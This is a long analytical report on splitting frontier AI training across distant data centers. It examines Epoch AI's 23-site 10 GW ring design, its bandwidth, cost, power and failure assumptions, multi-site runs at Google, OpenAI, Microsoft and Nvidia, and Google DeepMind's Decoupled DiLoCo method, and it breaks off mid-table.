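A 10 GW training run would need almost four times the power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov published in October 2025, divides such a run among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of new optical fiber would connect the sites in a ring.

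Sevilla and Troynikov conclude that the distance between sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run and less than 1% to the cost of construction. Their time estimate is sound if the run can use very large batches. However, the design leaves out hardware failures, and its assumption that the plants have spare capacity is questionable.

### What the run would compute

The size of the run follows from the power that one rack of chips needs.

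1. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 132 kW. Other computing equipment adds 10%, and cooling and losses multiply the total by 1.35, so each rack needs 196 kW of facility power.
2. Ten gigawatts can therefore supply about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs.
3. At their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, the racks together perform 1.8 × 10²² operations per second.
4. At 30% utilization, they perform 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, which Epoch AI rounds to 5 × 10²⁸.

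That is about 100 times as much as xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. It is more than twice the limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for ordinary models on H100s, but below their limit of 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. Sevilla and Troynikov assume engineers have solved the problems of coordinating GPUs inside each site, and calculate only what the distance between sites adds.

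Epoch AI's example is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. A real company would probably use much of this computing power for generating data and for reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide between sites. Epoch AI chose ordinary training on existing data as the hardest case.

### The timing of one step

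The sites train synchronously with data parallelism, and each processes a share of the batch proportional to its computing capacity. Tensor and pipeline parallelism run only within each site, so only gradients travel between sites.

1. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, 2,000 trillion tokens take about 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.75 seconds to process each batch.
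3. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits).
4. Each link carries 6 petabits per second in each direction, so sending the gradient takes 192 milliseconds.
5. Light needs 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, which adds 24 milliseconds for 4,800 km.
6. Synchronization therefore takes about 216 milliseconds, or 4.5% of the processing time. Over the whole run, that comes to four and a half days.

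Epoch AI rounds the synchronization time to 220 milliseconds. The switches at all 23 sites add less than a millisecond. Transmission errors would require resending about one packet per step, which adds another millisecond.

#### Why a ring

In a ring all-reduce, each site sends 2.2 petabits per step, compared with 25 petabits if it sent its whole gradient to each of the 22 others. Avesani and colleagues explain that each participant exchanges data only with its two neighbors, so all the links can work at once without interfering with each other.

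The usual ring sends data in one direction, and each piece of the gradient has to go around almost twice. Epoch AI's design uses both directions. For each piece, two partial sums start at neighboring sites and travel away from each other until they meet at a site on the far side of the ring. That site adds them and sends the total back both ways. This takes one trip around the ring instead of two, and each direction of a link carries the equivalent of one gradient.

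Other methods need fewer rounds, but their messages travel farther. *SHORTCUT* (2025) simulated 16 GPUs on a ring and compared ring all-reduce with recursive doubling, in which each GPU exchanges data with more and more distant partners. The ring was faster for every message size from one kilobyte to one gigabyte, because recursive doubling's long-distance messages crowded the same links. Its lead grew with the delay per link, which matters for sites about 200 km apart.

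#### How much bandwidth that is

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Sending one gradient over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 32 hours. But one pair of fibers can carry 51 terabits per second by using 64 colors of light, so each link needs about 120 pairs, fewer than the 144 in a standard cable.

The servers can also send that much data. The smallest site, next to the Rockford II plant in Illinois, would have about 1,530 racks with a combined network bandwidth of 44 petabits per second. Its two links would use 12 petabits per second of that bandwidth.

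### What the network would cost

| Item | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Laying 4,800 km of cable underground, including the fiber | $290 million |
| About 240 switches at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| **Network total** | **$410 million** |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

Epoch AI's network total is too low because it leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, a link needs 7,500 of them at each end, and the whole ring needs 345,000. Every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver adds $345 million to the total. At $10,000 each, the transceivers would cost eight times as much as Epoch AI's network total.

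The total also excludes the amplifiers that long fiber routes need. Epoch AI separately estimates their cost at $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or less than $5 million altogether. That is $4 to $8 per kilometer for each of the 120 fiber pairs, which looks implausibly low.

Actual spending on such networks is much higher than the estimate. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. These deals may cover many more routes than one ring. But even a $10 billion network, 25 times the estimate, would not make the project unaffordable, because it would equal only about 4% of the $240 billion for buildings and racks.

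*GeoPipe* (2025), a paper on training over shared networks, calls dedicated high-bandwidth links between data centers impractical because they are expensive and make poor use of their bandwidth. The links in this design would be busy only about 4% of the time, but their cost is a weak objection for a company already spending $240 billion.

### Which assumption breaks the design first

Let *G* be the size of the gradient in bits, *W* the bandwidth of a link in bits per second and *d* the length of the ring in kilometers. Synchronization then takes

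*G*/*W* + *d* × 5 microseconds

The next table shows the results of this formula with one value changed at a time. Epoch AI did not publish the results for the changed cases, which were calculated for this report.

| Assumption | Processing per step | Synchronization | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original design | 4.75 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Twice the distance (9,600 km) | 4.75 s | 0.24 s | 5.1% |
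| One tenth of the bandwidth | 4.75 s | 1.94 s | 41% |
| One tenth of the batch size | 0.475 s | 0.22 s | 45% |

Distance matters least, since the ring could be 9,100 km long before synchronization exceeded the 5% target. Reducing either bandwidth or batch size by about a tenth, however, is enough to miss the target.

A lack of bandwidth is easier to fix, because the company can lay more fiber. Light needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, and with a batch of 110 million tokens, 5% of a step is just under that. At that size, even unlimited bandwidth couldn't meet the target, so the design depends most on its batch size.

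The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from the results of Bergsma and colleagues, whose larger runs trained on about 100 billion tokens. The 10-gigawatt run would train on 20,000 times as much data. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, synchronization would add 79% to the training time.

#### The hidden cost of a large batch

The 5% target makes large batches look better than they are. According to the formula in the data-movement calculation, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum amount of data, while a run at a tenth of that size needs only 1.1 times as much as the minimum. With the smaller batch, the model would need 1,100 trillion tokens instead of 2,000 trillion to reach the same loss. Processing them would take 55 days and synchronization would take another 25, so the run would finish in 80 days instead of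 104, even though it would spend far more time on communication.

A single 10 GW site could also use the smaller batch, and would finish in about 55 days if its internal network could keep up. Compared with that site, the distance between sites adds 25 days rather than five. But the smaller batch leaves only 30 tokens per GPU in each step. Austin and colleagues put the minimum for Google's TPUs at roughly 100 tokens per chip with tensor parallelism, so the smaller batch might be inefficient even at one site.

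#### Hiding the exchange behind computation

All these figures assume that the GPUs stop computing while the sites synchronize. In practice, synchronization can overlap with the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of a step, or 3.2 seconds in the original design. If all of the synchronization overlapped, even a tenth of the bandwidth would be enough.

The real benefit would be smaller, because a site usually processes its share of the batch in several portions and the total gradient isn't ready until the last one. Only that portion's backward pass can overlap with the exchange.

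### Simulations that reach the opposite result

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, found a much larger effect of distance. They simulated two data centers with a total of 8,192 H100 GPUs training a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). At 1,000 km, training took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. They recommend placing data centers 10 to 100 km apart.

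The simulation exchanges the gradient of each layer separately, and the fast GPUs have little work to do on each layer, so the fiber delay occurs many times in every short step. In Epoch AI's design, it occurs about once every five seconds. If the 23 sites also waited for each layer's exchange before starting the next, a model with 200 layers would spend 4.8 seconds per step on fiber delay alone, and the run would take twice as long. The design therefore needs software that sends gradients in large blocks or runs many exchanges at once.

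Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work at the fiber manufacturer Corning, favor hollow-core fiber, in which light travels about 50% faster than in standard fiber. Hollow-core fiber reduced the slowdown at 1,000 km from 26-fold to about 17-fold, but in the 23-site ring it would save only 8 of 216 milliseconds.

Bandwidth has more influence in *GeoTrain* (2026), a system for dividing a training job among sites. In a simulation of three sites with a delay of 10 milliseconds between them, it put all the work on one site when bandwidth was low and used several sites when bandwidth was higher. The links carried at most 100 gigabits per second, far below the petabits per second of the 23-site design, but the pattern agrees with the table above.

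*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that nearly synchronous training is infeasible over wide-area networks because their links are long, uneven and low in capacity. It proposes hardware at the edge of each site that adds up incoming gradients to save bandwidth. The objection holds for existing networks. Epoch AI agrees that training over the ordinary internet would soon hit a communication bottleneck, so its design uses a new network to avoid this.

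Moving the training data is a smaller problem. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on combining sites that each have too little power, assumes that every site already holds the data it will train on. Even if the 23-site design had to send all its text over the network, one link could carry it in 11 seconds. The text comes to 8 petabytes, at four bytes for each of 2,000 trillion tokens.

### Failures among 3.7 million GPUs

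At the failure rate of Llama 3's training run, a system with 3.7 million GPUs would have an interruption every 49 seconds. At the lower rate of Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, it would have one every 82 seconds. Both rates come from H100 servers, so GB200 racks may fail more or less often.

With Meta's 10-minute restarts, or even the three-minute stalls of its fault-tolerant method, the next failure would occur before the system recovered from the last, and the run would make little progress. Keeping lost time below 5% would require each failure to stop the whole run for no more than 2.5 to 4 seconds, which is less than one training step.

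A single 10 GW campus would have the same problem, because it comes from the number of GPUs, not from the distance between sites. But the problem means that the four and a half days for synchronization are a minor part of the time the run would lose. Some sites or replicas would have to drop out and return while the others kept working.

The fast links would help a recovering site rejoin the run quickly. At 10 bytes per parameter, the model and its training state take up 720 terabytes, which one link can carry in about a second. The site could therefore copy the current state within a single step, as Meta's recovering replicas do.

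The long links can also fail. After one cable cut, the sites could still exchange gradients along the remaining chain, but a second cut would split the run in two. Epoch AI acknowledges that the links make a run less reliable and complicate saving checkpoints and scheduling work.

### Is the power really available?

Epoch AI calculated the spare capacity of large gas plants in federal records by subtracting each plant's average output in 2024 from its maximum. The 23 plants it chose have 10,031 MW of spare capacity in total. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produced 2% of its maximum annual output and accounts for 779 MW of the total.

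A plant like this is idle most of the time because grid operators reserve it for the hottest and coldest days. A data center can use it for most of the year, but on those days other customers need the same power. The average therefore overstates how much power a plant could supply to a data center at every hour.

#### Switching off at peak times

A data center that can reduce its consumption at peak times avoids much of this conflict. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) used nine years of hourly data to estimate that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new demand without exceeding its past seasonal peaks if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity. PJM, which operates the grid in a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, accounted for 13.3 GW of this.

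Epoch AI describes the condition as throttling the GPUs for 22 hours a year, a figure that converts partial reductions into the equivalent hours of complete shutdown. Norris and colleagues found that the reductions would be spread over about 85 hours a year on average, and that the data centers could keep at least half their power in nearly 90% of those hours.

Such reductions would hardly affect the training run. If one site has less power, it can take a smaller share of the batch, so the other sites don't have to wait for it. It is less certain that the grid has this much spare capacity. The estimate ignores the limits of transmission lines, and Norris and colleagues say it can't be used as an accurate measure of how much demand the grid can add.

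#### Contracts with the grid

Judging by the sites' locations, about 7 of the 10 GW would be in PJM's region. After Epoch AI published the design, PJM's July 2026 auction for the year starting in mid-2028 secured 6,831 MW less generating capacity than the region needs for reliable supply, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026). Another 7 GW of constant demand would roughly double that shortfall.

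The size of the gap is disputed, though. PJM wanted to hold a special auction for new power plants but delayed it when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Analysts at Jefferies now think PJM might buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

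PJM has also asked FERC to approve new rules for customers that need 50 MW or more at one location, which would cover all 23 sites. From June 2027, those that don't bring new generating capacity could still connect but might have to use less power during shortages. A data center that relied on an existing plant would fall into this group. The rules would suit a training run that can tolerate short reductions, but the company couldn't count on the fixed 85 hours from the study.

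Small sites would not necessarily connect to the grid quickly either. Epoch AI notes that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and even the smallest of the 23 sites is above 300 MW. In November 2026, PJM proposed a 12-month process that would study new demand and new generation together. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

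Some idle plants aren't allowed to run all year. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) describes a 397 MW unit in Maryland that may burn fuel oil for only 438 hours a year and had no hours left by August 2026. Wagner isn't one of the 23 plants, which run on gas, but a company would still have to check each plant's permit before counting on its unused capacity.

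Epoch AI considers it unlikely that these plants could all supply data centers, and lists them only to suggest that power exists nearby. That is reasonable, but it leaves the availability of 10 GW less certain than the network calculation.

### Why companies would build large campuses first

Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer one large site wherever they can get one. With 23 sites, a company needs permits and skilled workers in many places, and the fiber has to cross state borders. A single site also leaves more choice of training methods, since a future method might exchange too much data to work across distant sites.

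Utilities may prefer the smaller sites. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can more easily find another customer for 400 MW than for 5 GW, and it will have invested less in new lines. The owner can also add sites later without needing more power at the existing ones.

Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites of up to about one gigawatt, and to spread their computing over several sites once they needed more than 10 GW. In October 2025 it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of its own off-grid power. Colossus 2 exceeded that amount within eight months, so companies may be able to keep enlarging single sites for longer than Epoch AI assumed in its design.

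## Google's and Microsoft's linked data centers

Google trained a frontier model across several data centers almost two years before Epoch AI published its design for 23 sites. OpenAI has trained a model on more than one cluster, and Microsoft has built a dedicated network between campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia. These companies haven't published how much the distance slows their training. Nvidia has the clearest measurement, from a test on about 3,000 GPUs that compared two linked data centers with a single one.

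### Gemini Ultra

*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers. Google groups these chips into superpods of 4,096. Within each superpod, an optical switch connects blocks of 64 chips and can rearrange them in about ten seconds. Google kept a few blocks in each superpod free to replace broken ones and allow maintenance during the run.

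The training was synchronous. Google used model parallelism within each superpod and data parallelism between superpods, so the data centers had to exchange only gradients. The software scheduled these exchanges in advance to overlap with as much computation as possible.

Google also kept several copies of the model's state in the chips' memory instead of relying on checkpoints in permanent storage. After a failure, it restored the state from an intact copy. Goodput for its largest training job rose from 85% to 97%.

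### Gemini 2.5

Google again trained synchronously across multiple data centers for Gemini 2.5, this time on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each. Hardware failures interrupted the run multiple times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025).

Google handles failures mainly by continuing to train on fewer "slices", or groups of chips. When part of a slice fails, the system drops that slice and reconfigures the others, which takes tens of seconds. Training then runs at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovers. Previously, the whole run would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines.

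If speed falls in proportion to the number of chips, each slice was about a thirtieth of the system. In Meta's test, each replica was a twelfth of the system, so losing one reduced speed more. Meta also projects a three-minute stall after each failure, several times as long as Google's.

At three failures an hour, ten-minute restarts would take half of the run's time, while 30-second reconfigurations would take 2.5%. The Gemini Team's figures are close to the 2.5% estimate. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, and about half of the remaining 6.6% went to reconfigurations. The other half went to rare cases in which reconfiguration failed.

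Google also became faster at finding silent data corruption. On earlier runs, locating a faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. During Gemini 2.5's training, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared checksums from each chip, which usually identified the faulty chip within minutes. About 0.25% of steps were repeated because of suspicious results, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one error per 6,700 steps.

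Both methods were fairly easy to build because a single program controls the chips in all the data centers and has access to the state of the whole run.

Another 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers needed to debug the model. That left about 89% of the run's time for new, useful steps. The run wasn't necessarily less efficient than Gemini Ultra's, because Google may have counted debugging differently in the earlier 97% figure.

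#### How far apart were the data centers?

Google hasn't published the number of data centers, the distances between them or the total number of chips for either run. *Multicluster training*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's supercomputing website, quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that the first Gemini was trained at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. Kurian didn't define a site, so the sites could be a few kilometers apart or several hundred.

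As of June 2026, Epoch AI held that companies had demonstrated training across campuses only below frontier scale. Gemini Ultra was a frontier model in 2023, so if its training sites were separate campuses, Epoch AI's statement is true only by the standards of 2026, when the largest runs were much bigger.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a company video. The quotation comes from the transcript in *GPT 4.5*, another page on Lockwood's website.

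Tootoonchian said that OpenAI couldn't have trained the model with the same software as GPT-4 and had to change how it managed the state of the run. The new system was at the edge of what his team could keep running, and he named fault tolerance as the main requirement for the next tenfold increase. At first, training was also much slower than planned, with an estimated time to completion of around two years, which fell as engineers fixed problems during the run. Tootoonchian didn't say how much of the trouble came from using several clusters.

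It's unclear whether the clusters were at different sites. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says only that the company used "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". *Multicluster training* also cites a remark by Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Microsoft, that one job can occupy several data centers on the same grid. Those data centers could still be far apart, since a single American grid covers most of the eastern half of the country.

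In the same video, a speaker predicted that 10 million GPUs would one day work together on one AI system, but that not all of its parts would communicate with each other.

### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its new Fairwater campus in Atlanta to the first one, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*.

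A large run across Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses was hardly possible when the company announced the link between them. Atlanta had started operating in October 2025, but Wisconsin did not start until 2026. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, a Russian trade-press report, describes the Wisconsin launch and says that the campus is connected to Atlanta. Microsoft had finished the first data center on the Wisconsin campus by June 23, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

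Microsoft says it built its Atlanta data center so far from Wisconsin because it needed land and power. According to its *Infinite scale* (2025), Atlanta's grid is reliable enough for the GPUs to run without on-site generators or backup batteries.

#### Inside and between the campuses

Two layers of Ethernet switches connect Fairwater's 72-GPU racks and give each GPU 800 gigabits per second. Microsoft says this network can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The buildings have two stories so that racks can be closer together and cables shorter.

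To avoid congestion, the network sends the packets of one message over many paths, using a protocol called MRC that OpenAI helped develop. OpenAI says MRC runs at Abilene and in the Fairwater supercomputers, and that it has used MRC to train multiple models. This is evidence of training at these sites, but not that any single run used more than one of them.

Between campuses, the data travels over a separate fiber network, the AI WAN. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to it in a year, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other uses. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that this increased the company's total by more than a quarter. The 120,000 miles cover the whole network, not just the link between the two campuses. If Microsoft counts each fiber separately, as the industry usually does, the routes could be much shorter. A single 700-mile cable with 144 fibers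 would account for about 100,000 miles.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to *Multicluster training*. He didn't say whether one link can carry that much. Even if it can, 200,000 GPUs at 800 gigabits per second could together send 400 times as much, so tensor parallelism between the campuses would be far too slow. But the campuses could easily exchange gradients. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, a gradient of 16-bit numbers is 32 terabits, which such a link could carry in 0.08 seconds.

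#### Has anyone trained a model across both?

Microsoft presents the network as one machine. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, says that training now takes several data centers and that nobody else had reached the scale where this becomes a problem. His second claim is hard to reconcile with Google's account of Gemini Ultra.

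"One job" can also mean different things. Microsoft points out that training now includes reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation as well as the initial training on text. If the Wisconsin campus were used to train a model and the Atlanta campus to generate data for it, both would contribute to one project, but they would be largely separate systems. The link between them would then need much less bandwidth than it would for synchronous training.

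In its two announcements, Microsoft didn't name any model it had trained synchronously across both campuses, and no such run appears to have become public since. It said the network would shorten training jobs from several months to weeks, but gave no measurements.

Microsoft built the network partly for OpenAI, but OpenAI has trained its recent models elsewhere. It trained GPT-5.5 at its campus in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run so far.

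If that site was Abilene and the GPUs were GB200s, 100,000 of them would need about 200 MW of IT power. Abilene had 421 MW in late October 2026, before its latest expansion. OpenAI had needed several clusters for GPT-4.5, but for at least a while afterward, its sites grew faster than its largest training run.

### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

In 2025 Nvidia tested its training software on Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. Then it used the same number of GPUs, split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away.

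With two data centers, training ran at just over 96% of the original speed. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from one data center to the other and back. Light travels through 2,000 km of fiber in 10 milliseconds, but cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay. A link between the Fairwater campuses could have a similar delay.

Nvidia used only data and pipeline parallelism between data centers. To reduce traffic on the long link, the software divides the all-reduce into three stages, as Nvidia explains in an article about its NCCL library:

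1. The GPUs in each data center add up their gradients, and each GPU ends up with the local sum for one piece.
2. Each GPU exchanges its piece with a partner in the other data center, and the two sums become one.
3. The GPUs in each data center share the finished pieces with each other.

Only the second stage uses the long link. If each data center held 20 replicas, this method would send one combined gradient in each direction instead of 20. Each data center also keeps a complete copy of the optimizer state, so its GPUs never have to fetch parts of it from the other data center.

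The software also cuts the exchange into chunks and sends them while the GPUs do other work, so the GPUs keep working through most of the delay. This explains why Nvidia lost only about 4% of its speed at the distance where Papavasileiou and colleagues simulated a 26-fold slowdown.

#### How far the result carries

Nvidia sells the GPUs, the network equipment and the software for this kind of training, so it had an incentive to publish a favorable result. It didn't say how long the test lasted, how many times it repeated the comparison or how much bandwidth the link had. Its numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because it lists 375 servers with eight GPUs each, which makes 3,000 GPUs rather than 3,072. The difference is about 2%, half the size of the measured loss.

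The most important missing figure is the link's bandwidth. If the GPUs were H100s and each batch had 4 million tokens, a step took about 5.5 seconds at the reported utilization. A gradient of 16-bit numbers would be 5.4 terabits, so the link would have needed to carry at least one terabit per second to exchange it within a step. A company with a slower link would lose much more than 4%.

The test was also small. Meta's full-scale test used 32 times as many GPUs, although they were in neighboring buildings rather than 1,000 km apart. With 200,000 GPUs and the same model and batch, a step would last about 84 milliseconds, and a 21-millisecond round trip would equal a quarter of that. A company with that many GPUs would train a larger model with larger batches, which would make the steps longer again. Nvidia's suggestion that its technology could eventually combine more than 500,000 GPUs across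 data centers is therefore plausible, but the test used less than 1% of that number.

### The measured cost of distance

Google's goodput figures can't show how much the distance between data centers slowed training, because goodput doesn't depend on how long each step takes. If the links between data centers had made every step of Gemini Ultra's training 20% longer, its goodput could still have been 97%.

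The 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 has the same weakness. The Gemini Team attributes nearly all of the remaining 6.6% to failures, so any time the chips spent waiting for another data center is either counted in the 93.4% or too small to mention. The team says Google's network is fast enough for synchronous training, which suggests the loss was small. Utilization figures would show the loss, but Google didn't publish them for either run.

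| Case | Status | Distance | Published efficiency | Loss from distance |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Gemini Ultra | Completed run | Unknown | 97% goodput | Not published |
| Gemini 2.5 | Completed run | Unknown | 93.4% of time spent computing | Not published |
| GPT-4.5 | Completed run on several clusters | Unknown | None | Not published |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia's test | About 1,000 km | 49% utilization, 51% at one site | Just under 4% |
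| Fairwater | Announced capability | About 1,100 km | None | Not published |

At Nvidia's efficiency, two equal sites would do 1.92 times as much work on one model as a single site. Even if distance reduced their combined speed by a quarter, they would train a model 1.5 times as fast as one site, so the link would still be useful to a company that can't get more power at either place.

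## Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo: training without waiting for every site

The multi-site runs at Google and Nvidia were synchronous, so one slow site held up all the others. In April 2026 Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that avoids this. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and combines its progress with the others' in the background. If one group fails or falls behind, the rest continue without it.

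Google simulated training on 2.4 million chips with very frequent failures. Decoupled DiLoCo achieved 86% goodput, compared with 40% for synchronous training that can drop failed chips. The real training runs behind these results used only about a thousand chips and models of at most 12 billion parameters.

### How the method developed

#### DiLoCo: many steps, then one exchange

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the original method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". It divides the chips into groups, which Google now calls *learners*. Each learner trains on its own data for *H* steps, using an ordinary optimizer, and exchanges nothing with the others during that time. Then the learners compare how far their weights have moved. With *M* learners, the average movement is

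Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ*M*)]/*M*

Here θ stands for the weights that all learners started from, and θ₁ to θ*M* for their weights after *H* steps. Δ is called the *outer gradient* because a second, "outer" optimizer uses it in place of a gradient to update θ. All learners begin the next round from the updated θ.

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the learners' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, so part of each earlier outer update carries over into the next one. This produces a much better model than plain averaging.

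Using DiLoCo with eight learners, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. Synchronous training computes all gradients from the same weights, but DiLoCo lets the learners' weights diverge between exchanges, which can make the model worse.

#### Streaming DiLoCo: one fragment at a time

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but it still sends the whole model at once, and the learners wait until the exchange is complete. The links therefore need as much peak bandwidth as before. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. With 24 fragments and a cycle of 24 steps, the learners exchange one fragment per step. They continue training during the exchange and insert the combined version a few steps later.

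The learners still have to move in step with each other, though, so a failure in one of them stops the rest.

#### Decoupled DiLoCo: independent learners

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) adds a central synchronizer, a program that keeps the shared copy of the model. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The learners never wait for it or for each other. An exchange works as follows:

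1. After every step, each learner tells the synchronizer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported. In most of Google's experiments, one was enough.
3. If time allows, it waits a little longer so that slower learners can contribute. This is the *grace window*.
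4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and combines their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.
5. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to all learners.

Google allows two training steps for the whole exchange, so if a step takes five seconds, the synchronizer has ten. If reaching the quorum takes two seconds and transferring and combining the fragment takes three, the grace window can use most of the remaining five seconds without delaying training.

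In step 4, a learner's weight is

*w* = tokens × (tokens/steps)

The second factor favors learners that process more tokens per step, since their updates are less noisy.

#### An example with two learners

Suppose that two learners, A and B, use the same batch size, and that one parameter has the value 10.0. Learner A completes 24 steps and moves the parameter to 9.1. Learner B stalls halfway, completes only 12 steps and moves it to 9.7. Learner A has processed twice as many tokens, so its movement counts twice:

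Δ = (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3)/3 = 0.7

Without momentum, the new shared value is 9.3. If B had been offline, the synchronizer would have used only A's movement, and the new value would have been 9.1. A keeps training in both cases. In the earlier versions, A would have had to wait for B to finish its other 12 steps.

After a short stall, B continues from its slightly outdated weights and receives the new fragments one by one. After a longer failure, B copies the weights and optimizer state from A, then applies the updates that arrived while it was copying.

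The result of such a run depends on which learner reports first, so repeating it would normally give a different model. That would make errors hard to trace. The synchronizer therefore logs the order of events, and engineers can replay the log to get exactly the same weights.

### Simulated goodput with millions of chips

Google simulated clusters in which each chip is interrupted once a year on average. At that rate, a chip is interrupted every three and a half minutes in a cluster of 150,000, and every 13 seconds in a cluster of 2.4 million. The table shows the resulting goodput.

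| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synchronous, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

When chips fail, an elastic system like the one Google used for Gemini 2.5 stops completely for tens of seconds while it drops them, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo only the affected learner stops.

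Goodput depends mostly on the number of chips per learner. Eight learners that split 1.2 million chips have 150,000 each and reach 88% goodput, the same as a single elastic system of 150,000 chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares this 88% with 27% for conventional training without elasticity. Google already trains with elasticity, so the fairer comparison is with the 58% for conventional training that has it.

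#### How realistic is the failure rate?

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls its failure rate aggressive, and Meta's data confirm this. If the servers in Meta's 32,000-GPU run held eight GPUs each, each GPU averaged about nine and a half years between interruptions. Even Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs implies an average of 3.4 years between failures for each GPU.

If chips failed at the rate seen in the 32,000-GPU run, 2.4 million of them would have a failure about every two minutes, as often as 250,000 chips do in Google's simulation. According to the table, an elastic synchronous system would then have a goodput of at least 80%, and one with 16 learners would have about 98%. Decoupling would therefore raise useful work by roughly a fifth instead of more than doubling it.

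Google had no million-chip cluster to check these figures on, so its training experiments imitated the failures on a small system by leaving out the share of each batch that the failed chips would have processed. This tests how failures affect learning, but not whether the software and network would work with millions of chips.

### Quality of the trained models

The main experiment trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Google compared elastic synchronous training to training with eight decoupled learners, with and without simulated failures. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

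| Method | Simulated failures | Goodput | Text | Images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synchronous, elastic | None | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Synchronous, elastic | As with 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
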